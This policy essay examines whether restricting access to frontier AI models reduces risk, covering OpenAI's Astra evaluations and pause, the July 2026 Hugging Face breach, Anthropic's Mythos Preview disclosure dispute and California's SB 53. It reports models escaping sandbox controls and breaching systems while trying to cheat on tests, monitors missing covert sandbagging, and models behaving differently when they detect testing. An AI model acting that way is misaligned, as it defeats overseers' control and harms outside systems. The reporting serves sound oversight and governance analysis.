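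### Whether the model does harm in trusted hands

Trusted users can give a model harmless instructions and still get harmful actions, because the model may carry out the task in ways they didn't intend. Astra's test results are mostly encouraging. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

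However, on a set of these simulated tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 8.8% of the time, compared with 0.75% in the original records, which came from several models. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, good test scores overstate how well it will behave in actual use. OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

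The best reply is that a developer can watch a small group's use closely and step in early. How well that works depends on what the monitor has access to. In one experiment, OpenAI told the model Astra to attack a decoy server. A monitor with access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack, even when OpenAI had told Astra to hide what it was doing.

Deliberate underperformance is much harder to catch. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it tried to underperform covertly. A model that hid its abilities could test below a threshold it had already crossed.

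These experiments show what Astra can do when instructed, but not what it tends to do unprompted. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but did not test whether it does so.

### Whether the restriction outlasts the danger

A developer can lift its own restriction whenever its framework allows, but it cannot control when someone else releases a similar model. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match the relevant abilities of its own models. Once anyone can download a model with the same abilities, restricting the original prevents very little misuse.

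Even a short restriction helps if people use the time well. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", when AI can give defenders a meaningful but perhaps temporary advantage. If the maintainers of browsers and operating systems get a model first, they can fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model, so the danger shrinks while the restriction is in force.

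That reply is weaker for biological risks, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than shipping a software update. It is weaker still for a model that might act against its developer, because a few months of restricted use don't make the model any safer unless the developer uses that time to work on alignment and containment. A developer that relies on a temporary restriction should be able to explain what will be different when it ends.

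### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 0.4% chance per year that its new model contributes to a catastrophe. It adds the chances of catastrophe from misuse by users, theft of the weights, and the model's own actions in internal use. For chances this small, the sum is very close to the overall risk.

With general access, 20 million people use the model. Ten of them (one in two million) want to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one in a thousand chance per year of getting past the safeguards and succeeding. Misuse therefore adds 10 × 0.001, or 1%, to the annual risk of catastrophe. There is a 2% chance per year that someone steals the weights, and one theft in ten leads to a catastrophe, which adds 0.2%. Inside the company, the model carries out a million long tasks a year. One task in ten million ends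 in a serious escape, and 3% of those escapes become catastrophic, which adds 0.3%. The total annual risk is 1.5%.

The developer now limits access to fifty organisations with a hundred users each. It also loosens the filters, so a would-be attacker has a one in a hundred chance of succeeding. If these 5,000 users are as likely to be would-be attackers as the general public, they include 0.0025 would-be attackers on average and add only a 0.0025% chance of a successful attack.

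Stolen accounts add more risk. Suppose each organisation has a one in 500 chance per year of losing an account to an attacker who wants to cause a catastrophe. Across fifty organisations, that is an expected 0.1 takeovers a year, which contributes about 0.1% to the annual risk of catastrophe. Restricting access has therefore reduced the risk of misuse only about tenfold, even though it has reduced the number of users by a factor of 4,000.

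| Route to catastrophe (invented yearly chances) | General access | Fifty organisations | Fifty organisations, plus monitoring that stops four in five escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, including through stolen accounts | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Theft of the weights | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| The model's own actions in internal use | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| Total | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.36% |

Restriction removes more than half of the total risk but still leaves it above the 0.4% limit. Even with no outside users, the risk would be 0.5%. The developer gets below the limit only by adding monitoring inside the company. Monitoring alone would not be enough either, because it would leave the total risk at 1.26%.

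The risks that stay constant in the table could also rise. Spies who cannot sign up for a model have more reason to steal it. A company that isn't selling a model might use the spare computing power for internal work. If internal use reached two million tasks a year, the internal risk would double to 0.6%. A small partner programme needs fewer servers, though, which gives thieves fewer places to break into.

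The example leaves out the risk from the model's own actions while it works for customers. Restricting access would reduce this risk, but probably by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of users, because security firms tend to give a model harder tasks and more powerful tools than casual users do.

No developer knows these probabilities this precisely. The rarest events are the hardest to estimate, and in this example whether the restricted model passes depends on the figures for theft and internal use. A company could get the result it wanted by assuming a slightly lower chance of escape.

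### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 challenged the premise that a model does no harm when only trusted people can use it. OpenAI was testing internally how well several models could attack software. It found that the models got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and compromised parts of both its own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The models were mainly looking for ways to cheat on the tests, and OpenAI had not instructed them to target Hugging Face.

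The model mainly responsible for the attack was about as restricted as a working model can be. According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the company did not intend the model for public use, and only a few staff used it, for internal research. Vetting those staff more carefully would not have prevented the attack, because none of them asked the model to carry it out.

The model also had less protection around it than OpenAI's public products. The company had reduced the safeguards in these tests to measure the models' capabilities, and its monitoring of the models' reasoning covered most internal coding work but not these tests. OpenAI later found that the public version of ChatGPT's instructions and software could make a model over a hundred times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. It also found that the monitoring it has since introduced would have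 alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

Developers have good reason to test a model without safeguards, because they need to know what it could do if someone removed them. The mistake was assuming that the test environment would contain the model without safeguards. A company that treats limiting access to its own researchers as a protection in itself may be tempted to make the same assumption.

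A team at OpenAI noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant it was. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach on 16 July. An alert on 19 July started the investigation, and OpenAI connected the activity to the breach the next day. Having few users did not help OpenAI notice quickly, because the misbehaviour did not come from users.

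The incident was arguably a failure of containment rather than of restricted access, since no outsider misused the model. OpenAI believes, from retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the protection would have come from those safeguards, not from limiting who could use the model. The weakness was not unique to OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have both since said that their models hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

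### The August 2026 pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It reviewed the work case by case before allowing it to resume. As it explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

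Astra was the other reason for slowing down. It had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, but early results suggested it was much better at cyberattacks than its predecessors. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

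OpenAI took all these steps before Astra's general release, in line with its rule for Critical models. It also required Astra-based models to pass alignment tests before internal use, and then restricted their use for an initial period before making them more widely available to staff as coding agents.

When monitoring raised a highest-priority alert, OpenAI expected its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Counting the time allowed for raising the alert, a model might have about an hour to act. Although that is a short time for people to investigate, software can try thousands of things in an hour.

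### Astra's designation and release

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

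OpenAI's experts then had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, supervising it only for safety and to check the results. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some protections. OpenAI asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, and it did so in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

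Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which leaves some doubt about whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of Critical, because that definition requires attacks on hardened systems. This made little practical difference because OpenAI had begun tightening its safeguards in August, when it only suspected that Astra had reached Critical.

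OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, two days after the designation and 27 days after its first warning. It had concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. OpenAI restricted only the model's most dangerous functions. Anyone could use Astra with the standard filters, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through Daybreak Blue, where organisations can apply and individuals can verify their identity.

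For most users, then, protection against misuse comes from filters rather than vetting. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick models into giving disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This test covered the model alone, without the separate classifiers that also block dangerous answers. Four private firms that attacked the full system found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. In its own searches, OpenAI did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing attacks. It added protections against them and set stricter limits for accounts it considered higher risk.

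OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to outside users to deal with the model's own actions. The system reads Astra's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation if it detects a serious problem. But it runs while the model is working, so the model can take a harmful action before the system intervenes. For some API requests, the system can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

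A narrower release would probably have been easier to justify with the same safeguards, because fewer users would have meant fewer chances for attackers to find a jailbreak. OpenAI judged that it did not need this extra safety margin for most of Astra's capabilities. It based the decision on an internal Safeguards Report and published only a summary, leaving out details that might help attackers.

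## Whether release to selected partners counts as deployment

Astra was released to the general public with only its most dangerous functions withheld. Five months earlier, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. If that was a public deployment, Anthropic had to publish an analysis of the model's risks as soon as the first partner got access. Anthropic's policy did not define "public deployment", and people who read it closely disagreed about what the term meant.

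### The Mythos Preview release

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Before letting staff use it widely, the company held its first 24-hour alignment review to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). After tests showed how well the model could attack software, Anthropic decided to give it to a few partners for defensive work, under terms that restricted its use to cybersecurity.

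The partners started using the model at different times. Anthropic shared it through Project Glasswing, which had eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. When Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April, it said many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. It said it had also given access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not say when. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, quotes these passages to argue that Anthropic broke its own policy.

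Anthropic published the system card and a separate risk analysis, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the day of the announcement. In the analysis, it judged the risk of harmful autonomous action by the model to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far, but it was also better at getting round restrictions, and staff used it with more autonomy than any earlier model. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks at this level of capability, but thought the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

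Because the model was not generally available, Anthropic left out of its analysis every route to harm that ran through outside use. It examined six routes that start inside the company, such as a model sabotaging safety research, poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself to outside computers.

Restricting release to a few partners reduces risk less than the small number of users suggests. Several of the launch partners run cloud services, browsers and operating systems that much of the world depends on. A misaligned model working on their code could do more damage than the same model answering questions for millions of casual users. The contract terms limit what partners may ask the model to do, but not how it carries out a permitted task.

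### The two triggers in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, the day staff got access to Mythos Preview. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must also publish a discussion of a single model between reports, in a system card or elsewhere, if either of two events occurs.

When Anthropic "publicly deploys" a model that it finds significantly more capable than any covered in its latest Risk Report, it must explain, with no grace period, how the model changes that report's analysis.

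The second concerns internal use. Anthropic has 30 days to publish after determining that a model its staff are using could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Any model Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" qualifies. A footnote limits these risks to those arising from the policy's four capability thresholds.

Neither of these triggers clearly covers partner access, because the policy has no category for users who are outside the company but are not the general public. A model that partners use is normally used internally too, so the internal trigger can still apply. But if partner access isn't public deployment, that is the only trigger that can apply, and it is slower and narrower than the public one. The public trigger depends on general capability, so a large gain in hacking ability can set it off, while the internal trigger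 depends on four risks that do not include cyberattack.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of the model's hacking ability. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that the decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

### The charge that the analysis came late

Few dispute that Mythos Preview meets the capability half of the public trigger. In the system card, Anthropic called it significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the company's latest Risk Report. The disagreement is about whether and when Anthropic publicly deployed it.

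The post argues that Anthropic treated the April release as a public deployment. If so, the launch partners' access several weeks earlier should also have counted, and Anthropic should have published the analysis then. The author sees no principled definition of public deployment that would include the 40 further organisations but exclude the launch partners, whose "potential blast radius" is roughly the whole internet.

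The date of the duty depends on the definition:

- If "public" means anyone outside the company, Anthropic published several weeks late.
- If it means the general public, the first trigger had not applied even by 7 April, and Anthropic published sooner than that trigger required.
- If it covers the wider group of partners but not the launch partners, Anthropic published on time, provided the wider group did not get access before the announcement.

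The last definition is the hardest to defend because the policy gives no reason, such as the number of organisations or the public announcement, for treating the two groups differently.

A commenter on the post argued that the general-public reading is the natural one. Members of the public could not sign up for Mythos Preview, so on this view Anthropic had not publicly deployed it. Parts of the system card support this. Anthropic wrote that it thought it important to document the model "despite the lack of general access", which suggests that it did so by choice rather than obligation. In another footnote, it explained that it had renamed a section because "the model has not been released".

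Critics replied that Anthropic had invoked the rule itself. In the card's section on decisions under the policy, the company wrote that it "must" publish a discussion if it releases a significantly more capable model, and applied that requirement to Mythos Preview. It used "release" in place of the policy's "publicly deploy". The commenter suggested that this passage might have been left over from an earlier card, or from a time when Anthropic planned a general release.

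Anthropic's wording elsewhere doesn't settle the question. The same system card describes a decision to "release the model to a small number of partners", and the risk update calls Mythos Preview the best-aligned model the company has "released to date". The risk update could also have met the internal trigger, since it covers only harm that begins inside Anthropic. But the system card quotes from the public trigger.

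Another commenter objected to giving Anthropic the benefit of the doubt, saying that the company repeatedly implies a commitment and then falls back on a narrower reading when challenged. The commenter thought the company's ambiguity should therefore count against it. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it. There is a case for treating a safety policy the same way, because the people it is meant to reassure had no part in writing it.

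Interpreting "publicly deploy" as release to the general public fits the wording better and would clear Anthropic of the first charge, but it fits poorly with Anthropic's account of why it published. The evidence that the rule was badly drafted is stronger than the evidence that Anthropic breached it.

The rule's purpose supports arguments on both sides. Outsiders need the analysis once a model can affect them, and what the model does to a partner's software could affect anyone who uses that software. However, a duty to publish on the first day of partner access would rule out confidential pilots, which can teach a developer things that improve the analysis. For a model that finds software flaws, an early announcement might also alert attackers before the partners have fixed anything. A fixed grace period, like the one for internal models, would address much of that concern.

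### The 30-day clock

The second charge concerns internal use. Anthropic published its analysis 42 days after staff got access to the model. If it had found on the first day that Mythos Preview was in scope, the 30-day deadline would have passed in late March. By the post's count, Anthropic met the deadline only if it made that finding after 8 March, or if the model was never in scope.

Version 3.0 set no deadline for Anthropic to make the finding. A developer could use a model for months before deciding, and the time limit would start only then. The author would require a decision before internal use begins. That makes sense for sabotage in particular, since a model can start undermining a company's work as soon as employees give it access to their systems.

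Whether Mythos Preview was in scope depends on the word "significant". Anthropic wrote that the model's abilities gave it "the potential to significantly affect" the previous risk assessment, but concluded that the risk was still very low. The author asked Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's own models, whether Mythos Preview was in scope, and published the answer. Claude answered that there was a strong case that it was, because the phrase "above and beyond" already makes the comparison with public models, so the added risk need not be large in absolute terms.

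The author thought this went too far. "Significant" can easily refer to the size of the increase, so a rise from a very low risk to a slightly higher one might not qualify. It was also unclear whether Anthropic was using the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research, although staff used it extensively as an autonomous agent. The author left this charge open and considered the charge about partner access stronger.

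The author also doubted that the delay did much to change the chance of an AI catastrophe. The author was more concerned about whether Anthropic could reliably follow its own checklist, because later versions of the policy might require it to stop work under much more pressure.

### How Anthropic changed the wording

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the charge publicly. Its page of policy updates, which has entries up to 26 May 2026, does not mention the charge. In October 2024, the company used the same page to list several small failures to follow its policy exactly, including finishing a round of evaluations three days late. Anthropic has, however, changed the rule since February.

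| Version and start date | Public trigger | Internal trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Anthropic "publicly deploys" a model significantly more capable than those in the latest Risk Report | Significant risks beyond those of its "public models", under any of four thresholds |
| 3.1, 2 April | Unchanged | Significant risks beyond those of models in a prior Risk Report, under the same thresholds |
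| 3.2, 29 April | No change listed | No change listed |
| 3.3, 26 May, and 3.4, 8 July | Anthropic "publicly deploys" a model significantly more capable than all those whose main risks it has publicly analysed | Misalignment or automated-research risks that significantly exceed those of all models it has publicly analysed for them |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, five days before the Glasswing announcement, removed the phrase "public models" from the internal test. Under version 3.0, the test would have depended on whether partner access made Mythos Preview a public model. If it did, the next internal model would have had to be significantly riskier than Mythos Preview to start the clock; otherwise, the comparison would have been with Opus 4.6. Version 3.1 avoids this question by comparing internal models with those in an earlier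 Risk Report. Anthropic's changelog does not list this change separately from "minor edits for style or clarity".

The revision could not have fixed a missed deadline in March. It also left the public-deployment trigger unchanged, though Anthropic was about to announce a release that would raise the question of what "publicly deploy" meant.

According to the changelog, Anthropic next revised the triggers in version 3.3. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still does not define "publicly deploy". The internal trigger now covers only misalignment and automated research, so an internal model that is much better at designing biological weapons no longer starts the 30-day period.

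This is defensible for a model that only staff can use, because the main danger from biological misuse comes from outsiders, who can't reach the model unless someone steals it. Partner access undermines that reasoning because it lets some outsiders use the model. Suppose Anthropic gave fifty outside laboratories a model that was far better at designing pathogens but no more dangerous in other ways. If those laboratories did not count as "the public", neither trigger would apply. The next regular Risk Report would not have to cover the model either, because it need only cover publicly deployed models and internal ones that pose significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks.

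Anthropic could still publish voluntarily, and its past practice suggests that it might. Its August 2026 Risk Report disclosed an internal model called only "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no current plans to release the model "externally". Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models' capabilities.

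"Externally" is clearer than "publicly", since a partner is plainly external. Using it in the trigger would settle the Mythos Preview question, though the trigger would then also cover giving outside testers access.

The disclosure does not make clear why Anthropic kept the model internal. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggested that Model 2 might be specialised for internal tasks, or too capable or dangerous to release. Anthropic's report described the company's position as of 15 July, about a month before readers saw it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, welcomes Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they largely rely on self-reporting. The triggers have the same weakness, because Anthropic itself decides whether a model is significantly more capable or significantly riskier.

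### Evaluators, vetted applicants and two-tier models

The post's author proposes counting any deployment outside Anthropic as public. Failing that, the policy should have a definition clear enough for several disinterested observers to reach the same answer about any given release. A middle course would be to count a release once outsiders use the model for their own work. The three definitions give different results:

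| Who can use the model | Any outsider counts | Outsiders' own work counts | Only the general public counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only, as with Model 2 | No | No | No |
| Outside evaluators | Yes | No | No |
| Glasswing partners | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anyone who passes vetting, as with OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| The public with filters and vetted users with fewer, as with Fable and Mythos | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the filtered version at least |

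The main difficulty with the broadest definition is that it would cover outside evaluators. Before the April announcement, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to test it for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and used their results in its overall risk assessment. If their access had counted as public deployment, Anthropic would have had to publish its analysis before it had those results. A developer in that position might well invite fewer testers, or invite them later.

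It is reasonable to exempt evaluators from a rule about publication, but not from rules about containment. They often work with models that have fewer protections than the public versions, and Anthropic's models have attacked real systems during pre-release tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the practices under which Anthropic resumed outside cyber evaluations. By default, the model runs in an isolated environment with no internet access, and someone must verify that setup before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its assigned task. These practices do not apply to customers who use safeguarded models such as Fable 5.

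The middle definition works well for evaluators, but a developer could exploit it by describing customers as testers. Anthropic called the programme that gave its first outside customers Mythos Preview "limited research access", yet these launch partners were using the model to secure their own software as well as sharing what they learned. A workable rule would depend on what users do with the results, whatever the developer calls the programme. California's law uses a related test, based on whether a third party gets the model.

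OpenAI's vetted cyber access is harder to classify under the general-public definition. Daybreak Blue does not guarantee applicants a place, but OpenAI has not limited it to companies chosen in advance. A public library that asks for proof of address is still open to the public, and a vetting programme becomes more like one if most applicants pass. If the review is strict enough, the programme is closer to Glasswing. The number of users would not settle the question, because a hand-picked partner such as Microsoft might give more people access to the model than a small open programme would.

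Daybreak Blue also raises a difficulty that none of the three definitions resolves. Astra was already on general release, and OpenAI gave people admitted to the programme the same model with looser filters. Loosening the filters can make a bigger practical difference than releasing a new model, as Astra's test results with and without Daybreak Blue show. A trigger that depends on deploying a new model would not cover that change.

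Anthropic now sells its strongest models in two tiers, one on general release and one with vetted access. When it introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic said they were the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic published one system card for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and another for the 5.1 pair. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic described that pair as having the strongest cyber capabilities "of any model we have released".

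This arrangement solves part of the Mythos Preview problem. Fable, the filtered version, is public under every definition, so its release can set off the public trigger, and a shared system card then covers the vetted version too. But this works only if Fable comes out before the vetted version or at the same time. If Anthropic gave a new Mythos to vetted users months before the matching Fable was ready, the April 2026 dispute over whether such a release counts as deployment would arise again.

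The policy also does not specify whether Anthropic should measure a model with or without its safeguards. Fable's filters may make it much less useful for cyberattacks than Mythos, so Anthropic could conclude that it is not significantly more capable than earlier models, even though it might clearly qualify with the filters off. For biological risks, Anthropic has taken the more cautious approach of testing versions with the safeguards removed, but the trigger does not require it to compare models that way.

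The two triggers also would not apply if Anthropic later moved thousands of customers from Fable to Mythos, because it would already have analysed the underlying model. Anthropic might report the move as a noteworthy change in safeguards in its next Risk Report, which could be up to six months away.

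## What US state laws count as deployment

The state laws define "deploy", whereas Anthropic's policy left "publicly deploys" undefined. The definition doesn't depend on whether the general public can use the model. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Letting a partner only send requests to a model on the developer's servers is therefore deployment, just as giving it the weights is.

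A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and a large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. A developer can limit the model to a small partner programme, but it must still disclose the model's existence publicly unless an exclusion applies. Developers may redact details such as trade secrets and security weaknesses.

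### Previews, pilots and outside testing

SB 53 does not count access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" as deployment. This exclusion covers an outside laboratory that attacks the model's safeguards and a government institute that tests for dangerous abilities. The developer can collect their results before publishing, so the law avoids the problem that a broad reading of Anthropic's policy would create for evaluators.

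A preview run to gather evidence qualifies for the exclusion only if its main purpose is to gather evidence about the model. A bank that uses a model to look for flaws in its own software is evaluating the software. The developer may learn a lot from the bank's experience, but that alone doesn't qualify the access for the exclusion.

Suppose a developer gives a new model to fifty security firms for six weeks. The developer has probably not deployed the model if the firms only run an agreed set of tests and send back the results. If the firms instead use it on their clients' systems and fill in a weekly survey, the developer probably has deployed it, even if the survey turns out to be more informative than the tests would have been.

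Many pilots do some of both. SB 53 has no test for which purpose is primary, and doesn't specify whether the developer's purpose or the partner's counts. The wording suggests the developer's, since the developer makes the model available. A court would probably still look at the contract, any fees and what the partners did, because otherwise a developer could avoid the report by calling its customers evaluators. If partners come to rely on the model for ordinary work partway through a pilot, the developer may have deployed it without deciding to.

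SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic gave Project Glasswing's launch partners access to Mythos Preview. If the model was above the computing limit, whether this access counted as deployment depends on its main purpose. The exclusion applies if Anthropic gave access mainly to evaluate the model, but not if it did so mainly to help the partners secure their software. The label "limited research access" suggests evaluation, while the partners' defensive work suggests the other purpose. Whether the partners were "the public" makes no difference under SB 53.

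### Partners, contractors, affiliates and staff

SB 53's definition of deployment refers to "a third party", so giving one partner access is enough, and the number of recipients makes no legal difference. The duty to publish a report applies to a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer that published its report when it gave one partner access can therefore open the same model to everyone later without publishing another. The report must list any generally applicable restrictions on use, but SB 53 doesn't expressly require the developer to update it when a restriction ends.

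It is unclear whether programmes like Daybreak Blue need a new report, because loosening a model's filters may or may not count as a substantial modification. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to require one, so the answer depends largely on the developer's own criteria.

Employees are not third parties in any ordinary sense, so a developer that lets only its own staff use a model has not deployed it, however many staff it has.

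It is less clear whether contractors count as third parties, because SB 53 doesn't define the term. A freelance engineer who works on the developer's systems and tasks under its supervision is in much the same position as an employee. A consultancy that uses the model for its own clients is plainly a third party. An outside call centre that uses the model to answer the developer's customers could be classed either way, because it is a separate company doing the developer's work. The exclusion for development and evaluation should cover contractors who label training data or test the model, whether or not they are third parties.

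It is similarly unclear whether a parent or sister company counts as a third party. SB 53 defines an "affiliate" as a person or company that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, but uses the term only when adding up revenue for the $500 million test. One reading is that lawmakers treated a corporate group as a unit for revenue and chose not to do so in the definition of "deploy", which would make an affiliate a third party. The other is that a wholly owned subsidiary is not a "third" party to its owner.

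The Legislature also instructed courts to interpret the act liberally in line with its purposes, which include giving the public more information. That favours counting affiliates as third parties, particularly when a parent company uses the model in its own business, such as a search engine. If a court decided that affiliates were not third parties, their use would presumably count as internal use, which the developer's framework would still have to address, but the public would not get a transparency report.

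### How SB 53 covers internal use

A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, three of which directly concern models that stay in-house. The developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. It must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering by outsiders or staff.

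The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, explains why the bill also covers unreleased models. The most serious risks may appear well before deployment, and transparency reports cover only released models. The committee cited a state working group's concern that a capable model might deceive its developer and evade safety mechanisms. Large developers therefore send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models in internal use. An earlier version of the bill would have made those assessments public.

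SB 53's requirement on internal use is broader than the corresponding part of OpenAI's compliance framework, which covers internal use only for risks from models circumventing oversight. SB 53 includes that risk as only one example of what a developer must address. An employee who used an unreleased model to plan a biological attack would also create a catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI could reply that the law only requires it to describe how it "approaches" the subject, and that describing a narrow approach meets this requirement.

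Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so one that keeps its model in-house doesn't have to publish anything, though it must still report critical safety incidents.

### When internal use becomes extensive

None of the state laws defines "extensively". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how many systems it connects to, or how much the company relies on its output. The same model's use can be extensive by one of these measures and not by another.

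Suppose a company has 4,000 employees and two new models. All 4,000 occasionally ask the first model about holidays and expenses, while fifteen researchers run the second day and night as thousands of agents that write code and start training runs. If the company measures use by the number of users, only the first model is in extensive use, and the company could start using the second without the review that SB 53 associates with extensive use. The second model is much more dangerous, and it would be the only one in extensive use if the company measured computing power or access to important systems instead.

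The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in had only a few users, all of them OpenAI staff doing internal research. A definition of deployment based on the number of employees using a model would not have covered it. Even a better definition might not have covered the tests during which the break-in happened, because a company could argue that testing a model is part of developing it and not "use".

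The qualifier "extensive" appears in only one of the framework's ten subjects, the review of safeguards before a decision. The duties to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use and to send summaries to the state have no such qualifier. Kwon and Casper therefore overstate the gap somewhat when they describe extensive use as the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations for internal models. A developer that decides its use isn't extensive avoids the review at the outset, when it would be most useful, but not the other duties.

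The timing of the review is also a problem because the law ties it to a "decision", and a model can move from experiments into everyday work without anyone making one. For example, one team might try the model on a few tasks, another might connect it to the code repository, and after two months the company depends on it. Kwon and Casper add that the company may also change the model during that time by fine-tuning it on internal data and giving it new tools. Each change may look too small to justify a new review.

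Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release.

A developer can remove most of the uncertainty by choosing an identifiable event that triggers review. OpenAI currently reviews a model and its safeguards before the model leaves the isolated research environment for ordinary staff work, which is before anyone could call the use extensive. If OpenAI wrote this trigger into its compliance framework, the law would require OpenAI to follow it.

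### The duty to follow one's own framework

SB 53 sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. The framework therefore determines how much limiting access to a model counts as a mitigation. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

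What the law requires can vary widely with the wording of a company's framework. Suppose one company's framework says that only named members of its security team may use a model past its cyber threshold until outside testers have approved the filters. Giving even one partner early access would break the framework and therefore the law. Suppose another company's framework says that it will apply "access controls proportionate to the risk". If that company gave the same model to a thousand firms, the state would have to prove that the controls were disproportionate under the company's own standard.

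The duty to comply thus gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. Customers, journalists and employees can read the framework and may think badly of a vague one, which puts some pressure on companies to be specific. But a company's lawyers are likely to worry more about wording that could lead to a penalty.

A developer can also change its framework. It must publish any material modification within 30 days, with a justification, but the law sets no standard for the justification. Read literally, this would let a developer drop a limit on access, admit new partners the next day, and publish the change up to 30 days after making it. A court might reject that reading, because the developer must comply with its published framework, and the old version is still the published one until the developer publishes the change.

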